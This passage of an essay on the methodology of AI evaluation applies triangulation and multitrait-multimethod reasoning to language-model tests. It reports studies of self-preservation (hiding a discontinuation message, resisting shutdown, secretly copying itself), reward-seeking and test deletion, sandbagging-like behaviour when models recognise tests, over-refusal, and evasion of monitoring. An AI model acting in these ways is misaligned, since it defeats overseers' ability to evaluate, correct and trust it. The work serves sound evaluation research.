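
| Strategy | Right | Wrong | No conclusion | Average score |
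|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one method at random | .56 | .44 | 0 | .11 |
| Take the most common answer and guess if tied | .63 | .37 | 0 | .26 |
| Take the most common answer and draw no conclusion if tied | .56 | .22 | .22 | .33 |

The modest triangulator is right no more often than someone who picks a method at random, but she is wrong half as often. Trpin proves that withholding judgement is at least as good as guessing if its value is at least halfway between those of a false and a true conclusion. It can be better even at lower values. In a three-way tie, a guess is wrong at least two times in three, so its average score is −.33 at best, and withholding judgement is better if it scores more than that.

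This is a good objection to guessing, but much of the original result still holds. If a question has two possible answers and there are three methods, there can't be a tie. The .79 in the earlier illustration involves no guessing, and Trpin acknowledges that triangulation can do better than a random choice of method in such cases. His proposal also works best for answers that fall into categories. If methods give incomes in dollars, they will rarely match exactly, so a researcher who followed his rule would rarely conclude anything. If the methods are tied between two neighbouring income brackets, she could say that a household earns between $5 and $15 a week. Trpin considers combined answers like this but sets them aside, partly because it is hard to decide how to value a vaguer answer.

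He also limits his argument to what a researcher should believe. An official who has to decide by Friday whether to renew the placement scheme can't put off the decision, though he might decide differently if he knew the evidence was tied.

### When researchers report only agreement

If researchers draw no conclusion from a tie, they may also never publish it. Trpin recognises that discarding inconclusive results can contribute to the file-drawer problem, in which such results go unreported, which biases reviews of the evidence.

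Suppose researchers use the interviews and survey to test 100 claims, half of them true, and the two methods are independent, with the original probabilities of .8 and .3. The methods will disagree about 37 claims on average. If researchers publish only the other 63, readers will see two methods that never disagree and will think them far more accurate than they are. However, the probability that a published claim is true when both methods support it is still .88, because the researchers publish every pair of results that agree, whether both methods support the claim or neither does.

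Choosing among methods within a study does more damage. Suppose a researcher tries several methods and, whenever at least two support her claim, reports only two of those. A reader who takes the report at face value will give the claim a probability of .88. The table shows the probability that a reader who knows how she chose should give it, again assuming independent methods and a starting probability of .5.

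| Methods the researcher tries | Probability of the claim after a report that two support it |
|---|---|
| 2 | .88 |
| 3 | .81 |
| 4 | .74 |
| 5 | .68 |
| 10 | .54 |

If a researcher tried five methods and reports two supporting results, her report is weaker evidence for the claim than one supporting result from a researcher who tried only one method. If she tried ten, her report provides almost no evidence, because she would probably have found two supporting results even if the claim were false.

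Philosophers may have selected their examples in a similar way. Jacob Stegenga complained in 2012 that defenders of triangulation had considered only cases in which all the methods agreed, although methods frequently disagree. Heesen and colleagues answer correctly that their theorems also cover disagreement, but the theorems assume that the triangulator sees every method's result. A researcher can meet that condition for her readers by listing her methods in advance and reporting the result of each. If she tries five and exactly two support the claim, the claim's probability given the full report is .14.

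## What AI researchers mean when they call agreement between tests triangulation

An AI researcher can put a thousand questions to a language model (a program trained to produce text) in an afternoon, while a survey takes months. This makes it easy to try many tests and report only the ones that agree, so readers need to know what the researcher thinks that agreement proves.

AI researchers who combine tests rarely seem to call it triangulation. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 use the word, and none of them is about a model's goals. There may well be others, but three papers are too few to show that the usage is established.

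In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) gave eight models exam-style question sets, dialogue games such as Taboo, and tests of single abilities such as working memory. They argue that exams or games alone can't show that a model has a new ability, and that such results should be "triangulated with controlled tests". The purpose here is validation. But they also say that exams and games offer "complementary perspectives". When working memory correlated significantly with the games but not with the exams, they took this as information about what games require. This purpose is closer to completeness.

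The other two papers are about consciousness. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) traces how a model makes choices involving pain and pleasure. It notes that recent proposals for assessing AI consciousness "emphasise triangulation across multiple imperfect indicators", citing a 2025 paper by Patrick Butlin and colleagues. *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims* (Hughes and Nguyen, 2026) cites the same paper for triangulation, so these two uses are not independent either.

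Researchers who study goals and preferences combine methods under other names. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) pairs behavioural tests with an analysis of the model's internal representations. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, use the term "cross-validation". They asked Anthropic's models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore four virtual rooms of letters. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. They argue that if several independent measures correlate across many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that they all measure the same thing. If the measures disagree, the case for each one is weaker.

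Campbell would have recognised this reasoning but asked whether the two methods share flaws. Tagliabue and Dung assume that the models' choices do not come from a tendency to produce "human-pleasing responses". Such a tendency could affect both what a model says and which room it enters, and so produce the agreement. The two methods also differ less than speech and conduct do in people, because the model moves between rooms by writing commands. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models have no strong distinction between action and communication, at least in conversation.

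### Triangulation or abstention

Hughes and Nguyen, whose paper appeared at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), have the strictest rules of the three. They don't claim to measure conscious experience, only properties that theories of consciousness link to it. They want four kinds of evidence:

- what a model says when researchers ask the same thing in different words
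- what researchers find inside it
- how its answers change when they alter the conditions
- how much its style, such as expressed emotion, sways human raters

One of their principles, "Triangulation or abstention", still allows a single kind of evidence to count if it is stable and passes negative controls, which are tests that should show no effect. They also discount evidence that comes through a shared channel, to correct for shared flaws. If the human ratings are missing, they report no probability, because nobody can then tell how much of the behavioural evidence reflects style.

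They tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with only two of the four kinds of evidence. They asked three questions in five wordings each, and a judge model (a language model that scores answers) rated how specific, coherent and open about uncertainty the answers were. The score for each question is

r = m − 0.7√v

where m is the mean across the wordings and v is the variance. For example, a mean of .867 and a variance of .0194 give .769. The three questions averaged .80. As a negative control, the researchers told the model to role-play a fully conscious entity, and the score moved by only .01.

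They then altered the conditions in four ways, for instance by making the model's output more random or telling it to contradict its earlier description of itself. It failed all four tests, and three failures were serious enough to count as what they call inversions. They reported no probability because they had no human raters.

This is real validation, because the altered conditions showed that a score of .80, which would have looked impressive alone, was fragile. But the evidence came from fewer independent sources than it might seem. GPT-5.2 Pro was also the judge, which Hughes and Nguyen acknowledge as a limitation, and the criteria for the altered conditions rely partly on the same score.

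The bigger problem is that the scoring rewards careful writing, so a model that writes carefully would do well whether or not it is conscious. The role-play control doesn't rule this out, because a careful writer can also play a conscious character carefully. Hughes and Nguyen could have scored the model's answers on an unrelated subject, such as tax law, in the same way. If those answers also averaged .80, the original score would be weak evidence of consciousness.

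### Inferring propensities

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a method closer to Garner's converging operations. In *Propensity Inference*, they studied why models sometimes do things that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They built 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something like this and independently varied 12 features, including whether the AI was under threat of replacement, whether its goals conflicted with those of the humans, and the date. They then used 628,653 runs of 23 models to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour.

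Researchers study how the rate of a behavior changes because a single rate is consistent with too many explanations. If a model resists shutdown, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a prompt that manipulates it and could, with enough effort, have manipulated it into anything. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same might distinguish these explanations.

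Agreement still matters in this method. In 92 per cent of the cases where goal instructions and goal conflicts had a large effect, they increased misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of a general tendency, since a quirk of one model or workplace would not produce such consistent results. That is reasonable, but the 11 workplaces come from only about six scenarios. The team also had to adjust the workplaces until misbehaviour appeared, because the early versions typically produced none. Judge models scored all the runs, although the researchers revised the judges' instructions until mistakes were rare.

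One result from Järviniemi and colleagues shows how a test can come out as predicted for an innocent reason. In a workplace where the user wants to oppose a purchase of computer chips, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost never misbehaved unless their goals conflicted with the user's. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models had often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. A sharper conflict may be a good reason to ask, so the result is weaker evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals than it first appears. The researchers say their work provides no direct evidence on deeper questions, such as whether models scheme.

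### Four questions for an invented battery

Neither the word "triangulation" nor its absence shows what a researcher is claiming. Four questions help to identify the version she relies on:

- Do the tests differ in their flaws?
- Did she measure a rival trait with the same tests?
- What result would have counted as disagreement?
- Would she have treated disagreement as evidence against her claim, or as added detail?

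Suppose she suspects that a model is aiming for high grades rather than trying to finish the work. This is realistic because developers often train models by having an automated grader score their output, and a model may learn to aim for the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

She runs three tests. On a questionnaire, the model agrees with 96 per cent of statements such as "A solution that passes the tests is good enough". In choice scenarios, it picks the higher-scoring option 75 per cent of the time. In a coding task, 60 per cent of its programs pass the tests it can see but fail on other inputs. All three results suggest that the model seeks grades.

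### Three prompt sets and one judge

These tests have partly different flaws. A habit of agreeing would affect the questionnaire but not the coding task, which she scores by running the programs. However, if she gives the questionnaire and the scenarios in one session, the model's earlier answers become part of its input, and its later answers may stay consistent with them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that the link between models' self-reports and their sycophancy, or tendency to flatter and agree, collapsed when researchers tested the two in separate sessions. The link for honesty remained, so a shared session does not explain every agreement.

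A colleague has a simpler plan that leaves out the coding task. He writes three sets of 1,000 prompts and has one judge model decide which answers show grade-seeking. Suppose that 10 per cent of the answers really show grade-seeking, but the judge flags any answer that mentions tests, and 70 per cent of them do. The three sets might give 69, 70 and 71 per cent, which agree closely but are each about 60 points too high.

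This is within-method triangulation, because only the wording changes. Each time, the colleague sends a prompt, collects text and asks the same judge model about it. Agreement between these tests can't reveal a fault in the judge. Using several judge models may not help much. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that models' self-reports could match judge models' opinions but not humans', and that checking the judges against each other would not reveal this. In its data, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings of the models' behaviour was only .09.

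Some researchers draw the line between methods differently. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) counts direct prompts, paraphrases and translations as different methods in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. That makes sense for checking whether a result depends on English wording, but these methods differ much less than a questionnaire and a working program do. Larger differences can lower agreement substantially. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measured, among other things, how often a model moves from reasoning to planning. Two halves of the data from one task correlated .93 on this measure, but its consistency across tasks was only .50.

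### Pleasing the user

The three tests might also measure a wish to please the user. A user who supplies tests for a program presumably wants the program to pass them, so a model that aims to please may take the same shortcuts as one that aims for high grades.

Suppose the researcher thinks it equally likely that the model aims for grades, for the user's approval or for finished work. Each test points to grade-seeking with probability .8 if the model aims for grades or approval, and .2 if it aims for finished work. If the errors are unrelated, the probability of grade-seeking after all three tests is

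.8³/(.8³ + .8³ + .2³) = .50

The tests have almost ruled out finished work, but they can't distinguish grades from approval, so a hundred more tests like these would leave the probability at .50.

A single test of a different kind gives stronger evidence. In it, the user says that the visible tests are out of date and asks for a program that works, even if it fails them. Suppose the probability that the model still writes for the visible tests is .8 if it aims for grades and .2 otherwise. If it does write for them, the probability of grade-seeking rises to .80.

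Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, use the same idea on real models. They train copies of a model on two different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite, and in the other, these preferences are reversed. If the model follows the grader both times, pleasing users can't be the explanation.

They had first tried documents about one party at a time, but this failed even on models they had trained to please a known party. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. Using documents that gave two parties opposing preferences largely solved the problem. They also applied this method to a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training.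 The model broke a promise to a supervisor 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, but only 9 per cent of the time when the documents reversed these preferences.

Lack of ability is another rival explanation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that consistent failure may reflect a model's limited abilities rather than its goals. The researcher should therefore check that the model can write the full program when nobody mentions tests or grades.

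To fill in Campbell and Fiske's matrix, the researcher would have to measure both grade-seeking and user-pleasing by questionnaire, scenarios and coding task in many models, because correlations between tests can't be calculated from one model's scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to rankings of models on 56 benchmarks.

### Agreement and disagreement

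She also needs to decide what counts as agreement, because two tests can agree on one scale and disagree on another. Suppose that removing every mention of grading reduces shortcuts in the coding task from 60 to 20 per cent, and grade-seeking answers on the questionnaire from 96 to 80 per cent. In percentage points, the effect on the coding task is much larger (40 against 16). But the odds of a shortcut fall from 1.5 to 0.25, and the odds of a grade-seeking answer fall from 24 to 4, so both are divided by six. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds for good reasons, but a researcher who chooses the scale after seeing her results can pick the one that gives the answer she wants.

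Researchers sometimes have a good reason not to count a mismatch between what a model says about itself and what it does. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes how a model might say it recommends considering other people's perspectives, but advise against it when the other person's opinion is harmful. The self-report may still be accurate, because most people would give the same advice. The researchers know this from human answers they collected, so their reason for discounting the mismatch does not depend on the model's results.

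Højmark and colleagues faced a harder case when one model they had trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users on three of four sets of coding tasks. They attribute this to the training, not the measurement. They may be right, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users. But they arrived at this explanation after seeing the mismatch, and someone testing a model with unknown aims could not use it. They admit that if the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, they would not know whether to believe the result.

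The table shows what each version of triangulation would require of the researcher, and what she could conclude if her tests agreed.

| Version | What she has to do | What agreement would support | If the questionnaire alone showed no grade-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-method | Reword one of the tests | The result does not depend on the wording | This version does not apply, because the tests are different methods |
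| Multiple operationism | Use tests that share no judge, session or other known flaw | The tests probably share something besides their flaws | Her claim is weaker, or the questionnaire is a bad measure |
| Multitrait-multimethod matrix | Also measure user-pleasing by every method, in many models | The tests measure grade-seeking as distinct from user-pleasing | She checks whether the questionnaire measures user-pleasing instead |
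| Converging operations | Set the grader's wishes against the user's | Grade-seeking explains the choice better than user-pleasing | She needs a test that separates the possible reasons |
| Completeness | Describe what each test shows | A fuller account, with no increase in the claim's probability | She reports that the model says one thing and does another |

Some batteries fit none of these rows because their tests are meant to measure different things. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 tasks to score a model's harmful motives, dangerous abilities and skill at evading monitoring, then multiplies the three scores. A model with strong abilities and harmless motives gets a low total, but this doesn't mean that its tests disagree. Huang and colleagues check the total against how often models misbehave undetected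 in 400 simulated cases. If the researcher treated her own battery this way, three high scores would not confirm each other, and she would have to show that together they predict something she had not yet measured.

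## AI tests judged by the Campbell and Fiske criteria

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Meera Desai and ten colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to AI tests. They collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, each a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. They classed 17 of the benchmarks as tests of capabilities, such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 as tests of some aspect of safety, such as social bias or willingness to refuse harmful requests.

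Nobody had designed these benchmarks as a matrix in which every method measures every concept. Desai and colleagues therefore gave the same label to benchmarks with similar stated aims, ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings.

They first dropped eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model scored hardly better than the median model, so the rankings meant little. On the other four, the rankings depended mostly on whether models gave answers in the expected form. The instructions for bAbI, for example, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions got these wrong, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

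### Weak agreement about safety

Among the 48 remaining benchmarks, those that shared a capability label correlated fairly well with each other. Their average correlation was .29 higher than that of benchmarks that shared a safety label. Many of the correlations for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe text) were close to zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers with a Rasch model, the kind Kaiser used for environmental behaviour. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a version that gives each AI model one level for both with a version that gives it a separate level for each. They tested how well each version predicted held-back answers, on a scale where .5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Separate levels improved the predictions by .012 for benchmarks with the same capability label and by .032 for those with the same safety label. Both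 gains are small, but they are consistent with the rankings.

Safety benchmarks that agree only weakly may still be good, since a label such as "bias" can cover several different things, each measured well. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. This is a fair defence of the benchmarks, but it doesn't help a developer who reports a good result on one of them as evidence that a model is unbiased. If the bias benchmarks rank models differently, a good result on one is weak evidence that the model would do well on the others.

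### Capabilities that look alike

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. When summarisation was excluded, benchmarks with the same capability label agreed no better, on average, than benchmarks with different labels. A model's rank on a reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning benchmark. Thorndike's 1936 data on social intelligence had the same fault.

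Some safety benchmarks also seemed to measure capability. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. But the average difference was only .04, and Desai and colleagues give no margin of error for it, so this is one of their weaker results.

In some cases the connection is expected. The WMDP benchmark tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so a more knowledgeable model looks more dangerous. The scoring also counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and its score would be much the same if it had not known the answers.

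The clearest distinction was between refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal, which is refusal of harmless ones. Scores on the two correlated −.42 on average, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Giving each AI model separate levels for the two improved predictions by .062, a larger gain than for any other pair of labels.

The creators of over-refusal benchmarks hoped for this result, but a negative correlation does not mean independence. A single readiness to refuse would raise one score and lower the other. A Rasch model with one level can represent this opposite relationship only if the researchers reverse one set of scores. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour for this reason but do not describe doing so for over-refusal, so the .062 may partly reflect the direction of scoring. Still, −.42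 is far from −1. Some of the gap will be random error, but some models are probably better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers need both benchmarks in any case, since a model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything.

### Judge models and scoring formats

Desai and colleagues then asked whether two benchmarks correlate because they measure the same concept or because they use the same scoring format. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they used a regression to estimate how well a shared concept and a shared format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks when the other was held constant. Each benchmark appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A Mantel test accounts for this by comparing the result with those obtained after randomly shuffling the benchmarks.

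| How they classified formats | Effect of shared format | Effect of shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |
| Judge model, exact match, or multiple choice | 0.275 | 0.138 |

With two format categories, sharing a judge model's scoring strongly predicted agreement, and sharing a concept did not. With three, sharing a format and sharing a concept both predicted agreement, though format still mattered more. The difference probably comes from the reasoning benchmarks, which rank models similarly even though some are multiple-choice and others require an exact answer. The two-way classification counts these as the same format, so it attributes their agreement to format. The three-way classification counts them as different formats, so it attributes some of the agreement to the shared concept. Quoting only the top row may therefore understate the importance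 of concepts.

The choice of benchmarks also makes it hard to separate the effect of judge models from that of refusal. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a judge model, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do, so any two judge-scored benchmarks in this comparison are both labeled as refusal tests. The tenth refusal benchmark is a multiple-choice test from a collection called SG-Bench. Its rankings resemble those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests, and they correlate .50 with rankings on questions from a law school admission test. This is good evidence against that one benchmark, but a stronger test of the general claim would include reasoning benchmarks scored by judge models.

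When Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a different judge model, the gap between the two effects stayed at .58, so a quirk of one judge does not seem to explain it. The two judges could still share a bias.

Method effects are easier to see in the bias benchmarks, because several of them measure both gender and racial bias. They come close to a real multitrait-multimethod matrix, with the two kinds of bias as traits and the benchmarks as methods. If traits affect scores more than methods do, gender bias scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and racial bias scores from one benchmark. Instead, correlations within one benchmark averaged .72 higher than correlations between different benchmarks' scores for the same kind of bias. A model that is biased about gender may well be biased about race too, which could explain the correlations within a benchmark,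 but it would also make different benchmarks agree, and they hardly did.

### A bias test that tracks reasoning

In BBQ, one of the best-known bias benchmarks, a model might be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then be asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or may reason badly.

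Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated on average .15 more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, ignoring the sign of the correlations (95 per cent interval .07 to .23). In another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, models guess from a description whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and score worse if their guesses differ between groups. It correlated .14 more strongly with the knowledge benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, perhaps because a model that knows more about real inequality makes more unequal guesses.

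As a check, they applied the same test to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. OR-Bench correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any of three capabilities.

The other bias benchmarks agree so poorly with each other that almost any benchmark would correlate weakly with them as a group. BBQ's weak correlation may therefore reflect the group as much as BBQ itself. But BBQ's questions make the reasoning explanation plausible, and an earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues also grouped BBQ with reasoning tests. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. If it mostly measures reasoning, models will appear less biased as they get better at reasoning.

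### What models say and what they do

Questionnaires are cheaper than observing behaviour, and three studies from 2026 tested whether models' answers about themselves match what they do.

Earlier studies had mostly used human personality questionnaires, so a poor match between models' self-reports and their behavior might only have meant that human traits do not suit language models. Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead used 300 questions he had written about habits typical of models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He asked 25 models from 17 developers each question 30 times. Factor analysis grouped the answers into five traits, and the scale for each trait had a reliability of at least .93.

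He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three judge models rated every reply on the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows the correlations between measures of the same trait, which Campbell and Fiske would have put on the validity diagonals.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
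| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The results for guardedness are the strongest evidence against self-report. People and judge models agreed about which models were guarded, so the trait was observable, but the models' own descriptions did not match those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

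Verbosity is the best case for self-report. Self-reported verbosity correlated .40 with people's ratings, or .71 after correction for random error. But with only 25 models, a correlation of about .40 in either direction can easily occur by chance. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only .12 with the number of words the models wrote.

The responsiveness scores suggest that judge models may share a flaw with the models they judge. If a single trait explained all three sets of scores, self-reports and people's ratings should correlate at least about .31, the product of their correlations with the third set (.53 × .59). They correlated only .18, though Contreras acknowledges that this gap could be due to chance.

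Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues at Google used a more closely matched pair of methods in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They took statements from psychological questionnaires and turned each into scenarios in which a user asks for advice. Three reviewers checked each scenario, and 2,357 remained. In one, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked his savings or work schedule. All ten people who considered this case would have waited, while xAI's Grok 4 told him to book.

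To compare self-reports with behaviour, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios on which fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed. All 25 models rated themselves below the middle of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because the middle of a rating scale and half of a set of scenarios need not mark the same level of impulsiveness. Campbell similarly thought that refusing guests by letter was easier than refusing them in person. Self-reports also often failed to predict which models were more impulsive than others. This is more damaging, because different thresholds alone would not usually change the order.

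The results most favourable to self-report come from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues. They used Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which concerns people's intentions about a specific act. For example, they might ask a model whether it intends to turn cards over carefully in this particular game, rather than whether it is cautious, as in a personality questionnaire. They tested 11 models on four tasks, each in about 54 settings that differed in features such as output randomness and instructions. The table shows the average correlation between self-report and behaviour.

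| Task | Same session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

In a shared session, the average correlation for the first three tasks was .40, within the usual range for people's intentions and behaviour. Questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, even in the same session. So self-report probably failed earlier partly because the questions were too general, as in the research on attitudes to birth control.

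Much of the agreement nevertheless depended on the shared session. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive average correlation when the sessions were separate. For sycophancy, the models' self-descriptions were fairly consistent in both conditions, but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was not in the same session, so the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues call the honesty result provisional because they could not run one of their checks on it.

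The implicit-bias result was stable but reversed, so the more firmly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. Kocielnik and colleagues think theory predicts this, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Even if they are right, anyone who took the self-report at face value would have been misled about how stereotyped the answers were.

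Kocielnik compared each model with itself in different settings, whereas Contreras and Taubenfeld compared different models, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Suppose one model rates its honesty at 3, 4 and 5 in three settings and scores 7, 8 and 9 for honest behaviour. A second model rates itself at 6, 7 and 8 and scores 4, 5 and 6. Self-report predicts behaviour perfectly within each model, but the model that rates itself higher behaves less honestly. A developer could use such a questionnaire to predict how a change of instructions will affect one model, but not to choose the more honest of two models.

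### Questionnaires and agents

In all three studies, the "behaviour" was text a model wrote in reply to a prompt. Developers also use models as agents, inside software called a scaffold that gives the model information, carries out its commands and returns the results. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that answers about hypothetical situations are poor evidence of what such an agent would do.

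They imagine a questionnaire that tells a model its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working at the company would have to learn about the replacement from an email, which might arrive among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody would ask it to choose whether to copy itself. It could take many small, harmless-looking steps and adjust its plan after each result. Unlike a questionnaire, the scaffold might also give it a memory and prompt it to make plans.

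Some of their evidence directly concerns safety. In studies they cite, models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. In another study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, standard training corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Other evidence concerns ability. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success rate at an arithmetic game from about 7 to 74 per cent. This shows that scaffolds change what models can do, but not that they change what models are inclined to do.

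Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question remains open. Their argument shows that anyone who uses a questionnaire to judge an agent needs evidence that the answers are related to the agent's behavior, but it doesn't show that questionnaires are useless. If refusing is easier for models in conversation than as agents, Campbell's threshold account suggests that a model that fails the questionnaire will probably fail as an agent too, while a model that passes could pass or fail as an agent. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same requests in both forms and checking whether any model fails only in conversation.

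### Which models the correlations describe

A correlation across models also depends on which models the researcher includes. The open models that Desai and colleagues tested range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark results with standard factor analysis are often proxies for model size.

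Suppose that scores on two tests each correlate .7 with model size and have nothing else in common. Across models of all sizes, the tests will correlate .7 × .7, or .49, although among models of the same size they will not correlate at all. If the observed correlation is .60, the correlation among models of the same size is

(.60 − .49)/(1 − .49) = .22

For comparing two large models, the relevant figure is .22 rather than .60. Kearns proposes a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some error. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability when comparing different concepts, and suggest doing so in future. They repeated their analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups, so the older models do not explain those results, but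 each group still includes both small and large models.

Models from one family are not independent cases either. If results for five related models correlate .8, their average gives about as much information as 1.2 independent models, by the formula for shared flaws. Desai and colleagues allow for this by treating each of 31 families as a unit when calculating margins of error. However, the families come from only 15 developers, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 count as separate families. If developers reuse data and training methods from one generation to the next, the true margins of error are wider.

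Even with a perfect sample of models, researchers could not tell what one particular model is aiming for. Suppose that a questionnaire about grade-seeking correlates .7 with grade-seeking behaviour across hundreds of models. For a model that scores one standard deviation above average on the questionnaire, the best estimate of its behaviour is .7 standard deviations above average, with a 95 per cent range from about .7 below average to 2.1 above. The questionnaire is a fairly good test by the standards of the matrix, but this model could still seek grades less than most others do. To learn more about it, researchers have to experiment on it, for instance by giving it tasks where the grader's wishes conflict with the user's.

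Correlations across models also don't detect anything that all the models share. If every model flatters users to the same degree, even two excellent tests of flattery will not correlate.

### When a model recognises the tests

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. All the tests that trigger this change are reactive measures with the same flaw, even if they use different formats and judges. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mention this as a problem for most benchmarks.

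Suppose that a coding model deletes inconvenient tests in 20 per cent of real projects, but never when it detects that it is being evaluated. If it detects this in 90 per cent of the cases in each of three evaluations, all three will show a deletion rate of about 2 per cent. The results will agree closely, but each will be too low by a factor of ten. If one evaluation were more realistic, and the model detected it in only 50 per cent of cases, that evaluation would show a rate of about 10 per cent. Such disagreement between evaluations could help a researcher discover the problem.

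Recognition also limits what she can learn by adding more tests. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a model is safe. A safe model passes every test. An unsafe model recognises a test with probability .6. It passes every test it recognises and half of the others. The table shows the probability that the model is safe after it passes every test.

| Number of tests passed | It recognises each test independently | It recognises all of them or none |
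|---|---|---|
| 3 | .66 | .61 |
| 10 | .90 | .62 |
| Unlimited | 1 | .625 |

In the right-hand column, seven more tests add almost nothing, because a model that can recognise one test can recognise them all. To use this calculation, she needs to know how often the model recognises her own tests. Counting how often it mentions being tested would give her only a rough estimate, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it or wrongly suspect one.

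Models' ability to recognise tests could also distort a multitrait-multimethod matrix. If larger models are better at recognising tests, they will look safer on every safety benchmark. The benchmarks will then correlate with each other and with capability, even if the larger models behave no better in ordinary use.

### Unobtrusive measures of a model

The record of a model's ordinary work is the closest equivalent to the traces and archives that Webb and colleagues used. A researcher studying coding agents could count how often users restore a test that the agent deleted. Like the museum's worn tiles, these restored tests exist whether or not anyone planned a study.

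This measure has flaws too. A user may restore a test for an unrelated reason, and a user who never notices the deletion leaves no trace. If experts prefer one model and beginners another, the experts' model may look worse only because its users catch more of its deletions. Reading the full conversations would help, but there may be millions of them, so the researcher would probably need a judge model. That model could have the same bias as the judges in her other tests. Users may not have consented to the research, though using only totals would intrude on them less, as with the bottles in the dry town.

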